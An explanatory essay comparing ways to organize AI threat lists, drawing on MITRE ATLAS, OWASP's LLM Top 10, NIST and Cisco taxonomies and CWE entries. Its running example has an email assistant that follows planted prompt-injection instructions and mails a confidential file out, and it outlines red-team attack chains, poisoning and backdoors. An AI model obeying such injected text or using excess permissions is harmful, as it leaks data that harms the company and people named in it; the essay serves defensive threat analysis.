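# Organizing AI threat lists by attacker technique, weakness, asset or harm

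## What an AI threat list is and four ways to organize one

An AI threat list catalogues the ways people can attack an AI system and the ways the system can fail without an attack. Security teams consult these lists when they design a product, test it or investigate an incident. A list may be a matrix, a top ten, a taxonomy (which divides a subject into categories and defines how they relate) or a searchable repository of past cases. Whatever the format, compilers commonly organize the entries in one of four ways: by attacker technique, weakness, asset or harm.

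An attacker-centric list groups threats by what an adversary tries to do and how. One example is MITRE ATLAS, a US non-profit research organization's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A vulnerability-centric list groups threats by the flaws that make an attack or failure possible. An asset-centric list groups them by the things that need protection, such as training data, prompts, credentials or a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). A harm-centric list groups them by the damage to people, organizations or society.

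### The chain from attacker to harm

Each grouping takes its headings from a different part of the same chain. An attacker uses a technique to exploit a weakness, the exploit affects an asset, and the loss of the asset harms someone. A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack or failure, or helps the victim recover.

In MITRE's lists, a tactic is an attacker's immediate goal, such as stealing a company's data, and a technique is a way of reaching it. A weakness is a general kind of flaw, such as a failure to check input, while a vulnerability is an instance of that flaw in a particular product. In older writing, "vulnerability" often means either one.

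The chain predates current AI by decades. Howard and Longstaff (1998) drew up a version of it in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* because security organizations each used their own terms and could not combine or compare what they collected. In their version, an attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability and performs an action on a target to achieve an unauthorized result. These results are technical: increased access, disclosure or corruption of information, denial of service, and theft of resources. The risk model in the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), continues past the technical result into the part of the chain that harm-centric lists cover. In this model, a threat source initiates a threat event, the event has an adverse impact, and that impact becomes a risk to an organization's operations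 and assets, to individuals, to other organizations and to the nation.

Suppose an AI assistant that reads a company's mail opens a message in which an outsider has planted instructions, follows them, and sends the outsider a confidential file. The assistant is an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools such as a mail program or a browser. The outsider used prompt injection, which is text or other input that makes a language model follow instructions its operator did not intend. Someone filing this event would look in very different places depending on the threat list.

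| Kind of list | Where the event goes |
|---|---|
| Attacker-centric | Prompt injection, as a way in; sending data out by mail, as a way of stealing it |
| Vulnerability-centric | A model that does not reliably separate instructions from the text it reads; an assistant with permission to mail files to anyone |
| Asset-centric | Confidential documents; the mailbox |
| Harm-centric | Commercial loss for the company; loss of privacy for anyone the file describes |

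Each heading also brings different controls to mind. Filtering incoming mail counters the technique. Removing the assistant's permission to email attachments outside the company addresses the weakness, and storing the file where the assistant cannot reach it protects the asset. If the file leaks, the company can limit the harm by warning the people whose details are in it.

Some entries in an AI threat list lack part of the chain. Howard and Longstaff defined an attack as a series of intentional steps, which excludes accidents. AI threat lists usually include some accidents, because a language model can give a customer fluent but false advice without any adversary, in which case the chain starts at the weakness.

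### Main grouping and other attributes

A list's main grouping is the attribute that determines where each entry goes. Compilers usually record several other attributes too. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a top ten of risks to applications that run on large language models. The current edition (OWASP, 2026) includes explanations, attack scenarios, mitigations and mappings to other catalogues, such as ATLAS and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's list of software and hardware flaw types. A reader looking for attacks or controls will therefore find some of each.

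So a list can hold the same information however it is grouped, but the grouping determines what a reader must already know to find an entry and which differences are big enough to split one entry into two.

A list can also give every attribute equal rank instead of choosing one to organize by. *AVOIDIT*, by Simmons, Ellis and colleagues, classifies each attack by vector (the path the attacker takes in), operational impact, defense, informational impact and target. The paper compares how this scheme and three older ones classify SQL Slammer, a self-spreading program that compromised ninety percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Lough's scheme, which has four causes of security errors, classified it under improper validation and improper exposure. Howard's chain classified it as a script that exploited configuration and design flaws and corrupted information. In Hansman and Hunt's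 four dimensions, it was a network worm that targeted Microsoft's SQL Server 2000 through one catalogued vulnerability and caused denial of service. AVOIDIT needed two rows, one for a misconfiguration, which an administrator can mitigate by allowing only known connections, and one for a buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of its allotted memory), which requires a patch.

The same worm was assigned two different outcomes, corruption of information and denial of service. Recording more attributes describes an attack more fully, but it does not by itself make two classifiers agree.

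Published lists rarely stick to one kind of category, even in their main grouping. OWASP's 2026 list includes both prompt injection and misinformation. Under the definitions in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection is a vector that can lead to a range of bad effects, while misinformation is an outcome, namely incorrect or misleading output that looks credible enough to influence a decision. Excessive agency, also on the list, is a flaw in how the application is built, giving it more functions, permissions or autonomy than the job needs. The stolen file could go under three of the ten entries: prompt injection, excessive agency or sensitive information disclosure.

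Lists that mix these categories can use their terms loosely. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, from the previous edition, opens by calling misinformation a "core vulnerability" but then describes it as something models produce, which can lead to reputational damage and legal liability. Howard and Longstaff noticed a similar problem in the 1990s, when authors who set out to list methods of attack often listed tools instead.

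A top ten probably mixes techniques and harms at least partly because its readers are deciding what to work on first, and they know some problems by the technique and others by the harm. Misinformation, for example, often has no technique to name it after. The drawback is that entries can overlap. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, says the guidance itself stresses how much AI security risks now overlap.

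### What a good classification requires

Whether overlap is a defect depends on the standard. The classical standard in computer security is a set of six requirements that Howard and Longstaff took from earlier work by Edward Amoroso. Categories should be mutually exclusive, so that each item fits only one, and exhaustive, so that together they cover every possibility. They should be unambiguous and repeatable, so that different people classify the same thing the same way. They should also be accepted, meaning logical and intuitive enough for general approval, and useful for gaining insight into the field.

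Later authors have mostly kept these. *Encoding a Taxonomy of Web Attacks with Different-Length Vectors* (Álvarez and Petrović, 2002) repeats all six for attacks on web servers. *Towards an Improved Taxonomy of Attacks related to Digital Identities* (Pöhn and Hommel, 2024) includes a clear process for adding new items, which matters a good deal in a field where the systems change every few months.

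Mutual exclusion is the hardest requirement to meet with real attacks, because attackers combine methods. Howard and Longstaff pointed out that even if every term on a list of methods excluded every other, an actual attack would still belong in several categories. Two analysts may then have good reasons to put the same case in different categories, so the classification is no longer repeatable either. In the mail example, one analyst files the attack under the planted message and another files it under the theft. If their organizations later pool their figures, they will be combining counts of different things.

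Pöhn and Hommel give a longer example. An attacker finds an employee's details in a leak from an outside service, uses them to write a convincing phishing message, gets malware onto the employee's computer, and from there reaches an unpatched system that manages all the company's accounts. They describe this attack by applying three taxonomies in sequence: one for end-user identities, one for the identities of systems and services, and one for identity management systems.

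One fix is to classify each step of an attack instead of the whole attack. The categories can then be mutually exclusive for any single step, although the whole attack still falls into several of them. Howard and Longstaff's scheme similarly has layers. An event is an action directed at a target, and an attack adds the tool, the vulnerability and the unauthorized result. Howard and Longstaff kept the incident separate from the attack because real intruders use multiple methods.

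Others accept the overlap. Álvarez and Petrović admitted that one of their criteria, the part of a web request that the attacker uses, was not mutually exclusive, but kept it because it was informative. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, a scheme for incident-response teams, warns that an incident may fall under several classes. It also advises teams to stick to the main categories, since sharing the finer ones between organizations would cause confusion.

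Categories are easy to make mutually exclusive if the compiler gives up detail. Howard and Longstaff reviewed schemes that sort attacks by result into corruption, leakage and denial of service. They found that many attacks fit exactly one of the three, but that so few categories provide little insight. A list of every attack method would be too long to apply, and they quoted Fred Cohen's view that nobody can complete such a list because the number of possible problems is potentially infinite. They did not expect any scheme to satisfy all six requirements, and wrote that a taxonomy is an approximation of reality and will fall short somewhere. The compiler therefore has to decide which shortcomings to accept.

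### Attackers, assets or software

Three of the four groupings have earlier versions in threat modeling, the practice in which a team works out what could go wrong with one particular system, preferably before building it. Threat lists are more general, and a team making a threat model will often go through one to see which entries apply. In *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, written while he worked on Microsoft's secure development process, Shostack explained the division by the way people think about their own homes. They think of assets, such as jewelry and irreplaceable photographs, of attackers, such as burglars, and of physical features, such as a picture window or an easily climbed tree. Software teams can likewise start from what they want to protect, from who might attack it, or from a diagram of the design. Microsoft's process started from the diagram, since everyone in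 software can draw one. Shostack was not sure that starting from attackers was useful for software. His only comment on starting from assets was a warning not to count a part of the diagram, such as a web server, as an asset in itself.

The methods developed in parallel. Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues (2018) reviewed twelve of them in *Threat Modeling* and recommended none over the rest. STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg invented in 1999 and Microsoft adopted in 2002, starts from the software. The team draws the system's processes, data stores and data flows, then looks for six kinds of threat, including spoofing an identity and gaining unauthorized privileges. Attack trees, also from 1999, start from the attacker's goal, which forms the root of the tree, and the leaves are ways to achieve it. In Trike, from 2005, the analyst marks on a grid which actors may create, read,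 update or delete each asset.

Some methods combine these approaches. Shevchenko and colleagues describe PASTA, a seven-stage process from 2012, as attacker-centric in its perspective and asset-centric in its output. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* describes a similar combination, in which a team identifies a system's critical components and then uses intelligence about real attackers to rank the threats to them. The three-way division is still used in teaching. Microsoft's training page *Threat Modeling Focused Approaches* uses it, and adds that the company's engineers concentrate on protecting the system, while its penetration testers, who try to break in, also study the attacker.

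AI threat lists kept the attacker and asset approaches largely unchanged. The software-first approach corresponds only loosely to the vulnerability-centric list. Both focus on how a system is built, but a software-first diagram describes one system, while a listed weakness must be general enough to occur in many. The old division had no harm-based approach, though harm received some attention. For instance, Security Cards, a brainstorming deck of 42 cards, has nine on human impact, including effects on relationships, emotional well-being and the biosphere.

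### Three tests for a list

The classical requirements concern categories. A defender also needs to know whether a list helps with defense, which depends on how usable and complete it is and how well it maps to controls.

How usable a threat list is depends on who is reading it and what they are using it for. A developer reviewing a design needs different things from an entry than an executive deciding which product to cancel, so a list that suits one may be useless to the other.

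A threat list is complete if it includes everything relevant within its stated scope. No list of possible attacks is likely to be absolutely complete, so the practical test is whether anyone could detect a gap, and how.

Mapping to controls shows readers what they can do once they have found the right entry. Some entries include the control, while others require a crosswalk, a table that links the entries of one list to those of another or to a catalogue of controls. OWASP announced a crosswalk for its generative AI guidance in September 2026. The usual measure of mapping is coverage, the share of a list's entries that have a counterpart such as a control or a test. A list with high coverage can still be incomplete, because the calculation includes only the entries that the compilers thought of.

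## The case for organizing by attacker technique

No security team can defend against everything, so it makes sense to start with what attackers do. MITRE calls this threat-informed defense. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems, as "grounded in real-world observations". ATLAS takes the same approach to AI systems. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS*, ATLAS draws on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, who test a system by attacking it with its owner's permission.

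Attackers who succeed with a technique at one company will probably try it at the next, whereas a flaw in a product can go unexploited for years. Techniques also stay recognizable across products, so two companies that run different models can compare notes on prompt injection even if their code has nothing in common. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an assessment by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends the list of that name partly because the consultancy had found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

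### How ATLAS works

ATLAS is a matrix. Its columns are tactics, and under each tactic are the techniques that serve it, some of which MITRE divides into sub-techniques. Release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, and 14 of them link to a tactic in ATT&CK:

- before the break-in: Reconnaissance (gathering information) and Resource Development (obtaining accounts, infrastructure and AI artifacts);
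- getting in and staying in: Initial Access, Execution (running malicious code), Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion and Credential Access (stealing account names and passwords);
- working inside the system: Discovery, Lateral Movement (reaching other systems), Collection, and Command and Control (sending orders to compromised systems);
- finishing: Exfiltration (taking data out) and Impact (disruption, manipulation or destruction).

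The remaining two have no counterpart in ATT&CK. AI Model Access covers every way of reaching the model, from full knowledge of its internals to physical access to the place where the system collects its data. AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on the model, such as by poisoning it or by training a proxy model on which the attacker can practice.

Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* puts the totals for November 2025 at 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies, and MITRE has added more since. Each technique has its own record. Here is a fairly typical one:

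| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0002 |
| Name | Acquire Public AI Artifacts |
| Description | Attackers may search public sources for AI software, data, model configurations and parameters, especially the victim's own |
| Platforms | Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI |
| Maturity | Realized |
| Dates | Created May 13, 2021; modified May 27, 2026 |

The full description is several paragraphs long and links to other techniques. An attacker who obtains a similar model can use it to create a proxy, while one who finds parts of the production model can craft adversarial data (inputs designed to make the model err) directly against it. Some artifacts require registration, so the description also links to the technique for setting up accounts. It also gives defenders a lead, since a victim that hosts the files may be able to find out who has accessed them.

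The platform labels let readers skip techniques that do not apply to them. A bank whose only AI is a fraud classifier, for example, can skip techniques that need an agent. Another label, Enterprise, appears on techniques such as Search Open Technical Databases, which includes searching the victim's research publications. An attacker can do this without touching an AI system. The entry for this technique also links to the corresponding ATT&CK technique.

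Maturity is the most useful field for setting priorities. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced it as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. "Feasible" means someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means a red team or similar group has shown it to work against a realistic system, and "Realized" means real attackers have used it.

Readers can easily mistake these levels for levels of difficulty. Reading the victim's papers in journals and conference proceedings is rated only Feasible, though almost anyone could do it. The parent technique, searching technical databases generally, is rated Demonstrated. A team that filters the matrix for Realized techniques will therefore exclude some very easy ones. The levels also don't show how often attackers use a technique, or against whom.

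### What the sequence of steps adds

A case study in ATLAS breaks an incident or demonstration into steps and assigns a technique to each. The stolen file from the mail example would look something like this:

| Step | ATLAS technique | Defender's opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider writes instructions that the model is likely to follow | LLM prompt crafting | Almost none, since this happens on the outsider's computer |
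| The assistant reads the message and adopts the instructions | LLM prompt injection | Filter incoming mail |
| The assistant calls its mail tool | AI agent tool invocation | Log the call, or ask the user to approve it |
| The file leaves the company | Exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation | Block or flag attachments to unknown recipients |

A defender who misses the planted message has two more chances to catch the theft. The table also shows where monitoring won't help. MITRE notes that attackers can carry out some staging techniques offline, which makes them hard to mitigate, so a detection plan has to rely on the later steps.

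Many of those later steps also occur in attacks that don't involve AI, so the links to ATT&CK help. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release of ATT&CK has 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics (rules for finding an attack in log data) for enterprise systems alone. A team can use these wherever an attack on its AI passes through ordinary accounts, servers and networks.

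Linking a detection rule to a technique does not guarantee that the rule catches that technique. A case study in MITRE's *Blog Posts* examined 144 detection rules for Windows logs and concluded that ATT&CK mappings alone do not show the depth or quality of detection. The same must be true of ATLAS. A team could mark prompt injection as detected because it has a rule that catches one phrasing, even though an attacker can always rephrase the injection.

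Red teams use the sequence to plan tests. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends chaining ATLAS techniques and taking the steps before and after them from ATT&CK. A tester might poison the documents that a model looks up, use them to plant an indirect prompt, use a jailbreak (an input that defeats the model's safety restrictions) to escalate what the agent does, and misuse one of its tools to reach a database. The earlier credential abuse and later data theft would come from ATT&CK. Testing each technique separately might show that they all work, but not whether they can be combined into a breach.

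Defenders can also turn a written sequence of techniques into a script that reproduces a known attack on their own equipment. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has been developing this kind of emulation for AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that the first scenarios include prompt injection against an organization's chatbot. The code lets the user choose which model to attack, so a team could rerun the same attack after switching models. As of May 2026, the code's public release and its integration with Caldera, MITRE's emulation tool, were still planned.

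Attack sequences may be most valuable when a defender can compare several of them. Suppose one attacker plants instructions in an email, another puts them on a web page, and a third hides them in the description of a tool the agent uses. If all three need the agent to send a file to an outside address, the defender can stop them with one restriction on sending instead of building three filters.

MITRE looked for shared steps of this kind in its investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that makes decisions and completes tasks without continuous human oversight. Sundar (2026) explains in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the team mapped the behavior in OpenClaw incidents to ATLAS tactics and techniques, then drew the results as an attack flow, a diagram of how one step leads to the next. From this the team deduced the "chokepoint" techniques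 that attackers rely on. The investigation also found techniques new to ATLAS, which is a good sign for the method because it suggests the analysts did not force every incident into existing entries.

This would be hard to do with a list of harms or assets. Three incidents that all end in a leaked file look identical in a list of harms, whether or not they share any steps. But the method depends on the incidents being representative. Attacks that nobody noticed may not pass through the same chokepoints as the known ones, and attackers who learn that defenders have blocked a step will look for a way around it.

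### Two lists that start from the attacker's objective

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, is organized around the attacker, as ATLAS is, but it starts with the property of the system that the attacker wants to violate. An availability attack stops other people from using the system, an integrity attack makes it perform wrongly in a way that suits the attacker, and a privacy attack extracts restricted information about the model or its data. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a fourth objective, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. The index also has a heading for supply-chain attacks, which is not really an objective.

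Under each objective, the taxonomy sorts attacks by the capability they require. For generative AI, the four capabilities are control of training data, query access to the model, control of resources the model reads while running, and control of the model itself. In these terms, the mail attack is a privacy compromise by indirect prompt injection. It requires resource control, which the outsider has because they can put text where the assistant will read it.

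Capabilities are useful because the owner can often work out who has them without knowing anything about actual attackers. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker plants a hidden trigger during training and later puts the same trigger in an input to cause an error. Vassilev and colleagues note that this normally requires control of both training and testing data. A company that trained its model entirely on its own records might therefore give backdoors a low priority, but it would need to check its suppliers first, because an attacker can also insert a backdoor by tampering with the source code, particularly where an outside firm does the training.

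Sorting by objective leads to repetition. Prompt injection appears in the generative AI index under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, with the same identifier each time, because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, the same technique can serve different goals. This breaks the classical rule of mutual exclusion but causes few problems in practice, since the shared identifier lets a reader count the attack once. The taxonomy lacks ATLAS's sequence and instead classifies an attack by the stage of the model's life cycle (training or deployment), which is too coarse for reconstructing an incident step by step.

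Vassilev and colleagues also cover less than their title might suggest. They leave out failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, and leave attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional security taxonomies. They do not claim to be exhaustive even within that scope. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on November 9 and is accepting comments until December 18. The draft focuses on agents, indexes attacks on them separately, and still classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

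Cisco's list is the more ambitious of the two. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, divide threats into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. They decided not to catalogue the next level down, procedures such as particular encodings or scripts, because there are too many and they change too fast. Every attacker-centric list has to stop at some level of detail, and it is helpful that they say explicitly where theirs stops.

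Unlike NIST, Cisco lists each technique under only one objective. This keeps the list tidy, but some of the placements are odd. Detection evasion goes under supply-chain compromise, although Chang and colleagues acknowledge that it can help with nearly every other objective. They suggest using the objectives to choose tests, but a team that did this and left out supply chains could miss detection evasion. Some objectives are also hard to tell apart from techniques. "Jailbreak" is the name of both an objective and the only technique under it, and few attackers want a jailbreak for its own sake. ATLAS avoids some of this trouble because its tactics are only immediate goals, which an analyst can often infer from what the attacker did next without guessing at a motive.

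The framework's main innovation is to extend an attacker-centric list to cover harmful content. Chang and colleagues argue that attack techniques and harmful content belong in one list because attackers combine them, for example by using prompt injection to make a model produce hate speech. With a combined list, a red team could test every jailbreak against every kind of prohibited content, which is sensible but awkward to do with two unconnected lists.

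However, the content categories fit the structure badly because they list harms rather than attacker techniques. All 25 are subtechniques of a single technique, "Harmful Content", and they make up more than a fifth of the list's subtechniques. They include profanity, hallucination and unauthorized medical advice, none of which is a variant of an attack method. A model can produce all three without an attacker.

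### Does the list only cover past attacks?

Chang and colleagues designed Cisco's framework partly to fill gaps they saw in ATLAS. They object that ATLAS relies on documented attacks instead of covering potential ones, leaves out content safety, and does not prescribe controls or governance. They also consider it weak on multimodal attacks (which use images, audio or video as well as text) and multi-agent systems. In their comparison of frameworks, only their own has a "yes" in all seven rows, so their reasons deserve more attention than the scores.

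The complaint about documented attacks is the most serious because it challenges the principle behind the list. Defenders who prepare only for what attackers have already done will be late for anything new. MITRE had already partly addressed this when the Cisco report came out in December 2025. It had added the maturity levels that autumn, and a technique can be rated Feasible once a researcher has made it work, even if it has had no victims. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases and published its first Rapid Response Report, which Cunningham and Dotter describe as a faster way to analyze emerging incidents and give defenders timely guidance.

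These measures shorten the delay without removing it. Monthly releases and rapid reports still follow an incident, and even a Feasible technique is listed only after someone has tried it. The delay may be better than the alternative, because a list open to anything plausible would grow very long, and its readers would have no evidence for ranking most of it. Admitting Feasible techniques weakens the original argument a little, because defenders are preparing for what researchers have done, not only what attackers have done. But the label lets readers distinguish these techniques from those used in attacks, so including them seems better than leaving the research out.

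Cisco's comparison gives ATLAS a flat "no" for covering multi-agent systems and tools, which looks too harsh, or at least went out of date quickly. MITRE's autumn 2025 update included techniques for agents, developed with the security company Zenity. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) rates the exploitation of trust between agents among ATLAS's strongest areas, along with prompt injection and supply chains, even though it assessed an older edition with 14 tactics. The two assessments probably used different standards for what counts as covering a topic. ATLAS does have gaps, but Cisco's one-word rating is too coarse to identify them.

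ATLAS's omission of content safety is better understood as a limit of scope. ATLAS covers what adversaries do to AI systems, so a team worried about a chatbot giving bad advice when no attacker is involved needs another list. Cisco's difficulty fitting content categories under attack techniques suggests that a separate list is cleaner.

The last complaint is partly right. ATLAS does include controls, in the form of mitigations, but it has little on governance, such as who may approve a deployment or accept a risk, so an organization will have to get that elsewhere. Cisco's framework was not much more complete at its release. Chang and colleagues wrote that each objective can map to preventive, detective and corrective controls, but that the first version did not cover these comprehensively.

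### Defending against an unknown attacker

Organizing by attacker technique assumes that somebody knows what attackers do. Shostack doubted that starting from attackers was useful for software. A small company with a new AI product may not know who would want to attack it.

A shared list partly solves this problem, because the company can learn from other people's experience. For example, it can learn how a prompt injection works without having suffered one. Some of this experience comes from AI developers, who can see some attackers at work on their own services. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) describes a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, conducted to examine how well the security community's existing frameworks still work. However, those account holders were using AI to attack other targets,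 so the study is less informative about how people attack AI systems.

Defenders have less evidence from attacks on others to learn from for AI than for conventional systems. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK documents 182 groups of attackers and 61 campaigns. A bank can look up the groups that target banks and start with their techniques. ATLAS had 42 case studies in late 2025, and its evidence includes demonstrations by researchers and red teams, who choose targets for their own reasons. A company can use ATLAS to learn that an attack is possible, and sometimes that it has happened, but will find it harder to estimate how likely it is to face that attack. Thefts that nobody detected will also be missing from ATLAS.

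The alternative, which security researchers routinely use, is to assume a hypothetical attacker instead of describing a real one. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing and uses the same interface as everyone else. They acknowledge that the white-box assumption is very strong, but say researchers make it to test a system against the worst case. A defense that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one who knows less.

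For the mail assistant, the company would then assume that someone will send a malicious message, that the sender knows exactly how the assistant works, and that the injection will sometimes succeed. It would study what the assistant can do after a successful injection instead of who might send one. This is sound practice, but most of the work is then examining the company's own system, and the list of attacker techniques serves mainly to check that the assumed attacker is strong enough. Intel raises the related objection that an attacker-centric list requires a new analysis of every new attack.

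Defenders who assume the worst also lose the main attraction of threat-informed defense, which is that it gives them a reason to deal with some threats before others, because an all-knowing attacker could use almost any technique in the matrix. A defender with little information will probably do best to combine the two approaches by ruling out attacks that need a capability no outsider has, starting with the Realized techniques among the rest, and treating a low maturity rating as a lack of evidence rather than reassurance.

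## The case for organizing by weakness

The main argument for a vulnerability-centric list is that a company knows its own product and can change it, even when it has no idea who might attack. If the mail assistant cannot send files outside the company, an outsider can't use a planted message to make it send one out, however clever the wording. The same restriction keeps the assistant from accidentally sending a confidential file to the wrong person outside the company, an accident that a list of attacker techniques would probably not cover.

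OWASP and MITRE both make this case, with lists of very different sizes. MITRE's CWE, which turned 20 in September 2026, covers every kind of software and hardware. Its October release, CWE 5.0, lists 956 weaknesses (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026), while OWASP's list for language model applications has ten.

### What an entry contains

One example is excessive agency, third on OWASP's 2026 list. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the previous edition, defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The entry then gives common triggers, root causes, examples and mitigations.

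The triggers are a mixed group. A model may hallucinate because it is poor or because someone wrote a bad prompt. A malicious user may inject instructions, or a compromised agent may pass them on. The root causes are much tidier. There are three, and Infosecurity Magazine reports the same three from the 2026 text. In the mail assistant they might look like this:

| Root cause | In the mail assistant | Repair |
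|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | Its job is to summarize mail, but its mail tool can also send | Supply a tool that only reads |
| Excessive permissions | It opens documents through an account that can read every employee's files | Use an account limited to the current user's files |
| Excessive autonomy | It sends attachments without asking anyone | Make the user confirm each one |

The second row closely resembles an OWASP example, in which a tool for reading one user's documents connects through a privileged account that can access every user's documents.

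None of these repairs depends on the trigger. A tool that can only read cannot send the file, whether an attacker tricked the model or the model made a mistake. A list organized by attacker would need separate entries for the malicious user and the compromised agent, and would have no entry that fits the hallucination.

Deciding what counts as excessive is difficult. If the assistant's job includes sending contracts to clients, it needs to send files outside the company, so the company can't remove that ability. The company can still ask the user to confirm each attachment, but a user who confirms fifty a day may stop reading them.

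Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, objects to the entry more fundamentally. He told the software security company ReversingLabs that a system can only repair itself if it has enough agency, and that restricting that agency will leave organizations with something less capable and less secure. This may be true of an agent whose job is to find and fix security flaws, but giving a mail assistant access to every employee's files seems unlikely to help it fix anything.

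### From a general weakness to a numbered vulnerability

A CWE weakness found in a particular product can get its own number in a separate catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). For example, CVE-2024-3303 is a vulnerability in GitLab, a software development platform. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue in three ranges of GitLab versions, according to the record in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database. The record links the vulnerability to CWE-1427, the weakness the page is named after.

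A company that runs GitLab needs the CVE record to decide whether to upgrade. A developer building something else doesn't need GitLab's version numbers, but can read CWE-1427 and avoid the same mistake.

CWE arranges weaknesses by how abstract they are, from "pillars" at the top through "classes" and "bases" to "variants", which usually apply to one language or technology. CWE-1427 is a base, so it is specific enough to suggest how to detect and prevent the flaw. It belongs under the class for command injection, in which outside input changes a command that one piece of software sends to another.

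Relatively few weaknesses are peculiar to AI. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, which gathers the relevant entries, had 17 in April 2026, and only four were in its AI-specific group. One of the four is about systems that recognize things like images and audio. The other three apply to language models:

- CWE-1426, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output: the product does not adequately check that the model's output fits its security, content or privacy policy.
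- CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting: the product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's instructions.
- CWE-1434, Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters: the product runs the model with settings that produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs.

MITRE left the membership of this group unchanged in CWE 5.0.

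The remaining 13 are ordinary software weaknesses, such as missing authorization checks, that often turn up in AI products too. One of them, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges, has "Excessive Agency" as an alternative name. OWASP uses that term more broadly, to cover surplus functions and unapproved actions as well as excess privileges.

MITRE notes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. This supports the vulnerability-centric view, since developers have had decades to learn how to fix those weaknesses. But only four of the more than 900 entries are specific to AI. MITRE says that much of the latest research has focused on attacks, and that it is still hard to distinguish common AI attacks from the weaknesses behind them.

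New entries come through a working group, which Cisco says takes submissions from the community and decides which are in scope. This can take months. A researcher at the security company Praetorian submitted CWE-1427 in June 2024, and MITRE published it that November, when prompt injection was already well known.

### The 2026 Top 10 and the agentic list

OWASP's list is more selective than CWE and looser about what counts as a weakness. The third column below gives each entry's rank in the 2025 edition, and the last column shows which part of the chain from attacker to harm the entry's name describes. OWASP doesn't label its entries this way, and a few of the labels are debatable.

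| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | What the name describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Technique |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Outcome |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | Weakness |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | Where weaknesses come from: outside models, data and software |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Technique |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Weakness (missing limits), or the bill that results |
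| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Outcome |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | Outcome |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Weakness in how an application stores and searches text as numbers |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Weakness: passing a model's output to other software unchecked |

So three of the ten are really outcomes. If the flaws that could allow an entry have nothing in common, it is probably an outcome. Sensitive information might leak because an attacker planted instructions, because the application had access to too many files, or because someone trained the model on personal records. Each cause needs a different fix, so a developer who looks up the outcome still has to work out which weakness they have.

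OWASP's advice sometimes identifies the missing weakness. Hidden context is text that the model sees and the user does not, such as the developer's instructions, tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes OWASP's guide at length, reports that OWASP tells developers to assume outsiders can discover all hidden context. So the weakness is relying on that text to stay secret. A developer who never puts a password in it has fixed this weakness, even if the text leaks.

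A weakness can broaden while keeping its name, as unbounded consumption has. OWASP now treats it mainly as a cost problem, because an attacker can trigger expensive computation for almost nothing. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can become dozens or hundreds of operations. Limiting the number of requests is therefore no longer enough, and applications also need caps on spending, steps and tool calls. These caps will also stop an agent that gets stuck in a loop and runs up similar costs without any attacker.

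OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to Respan, the older list covers a model that is a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools to call, memory between sessions and downstream consequences. Many incidents could fall under either list, and OWASP advises reading both. The mail assistant needs both because it is part of a mail application but can also act through it. Like the older list, the agentic list is not purely vulnerability-centric. Of the first two risks that Tenable (2025) lists from it, agent goal hijack and tool misuse, at least the first describes an attacker's action, which is manipulating an agent's core objectives.

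### How OWASP ranked the entries

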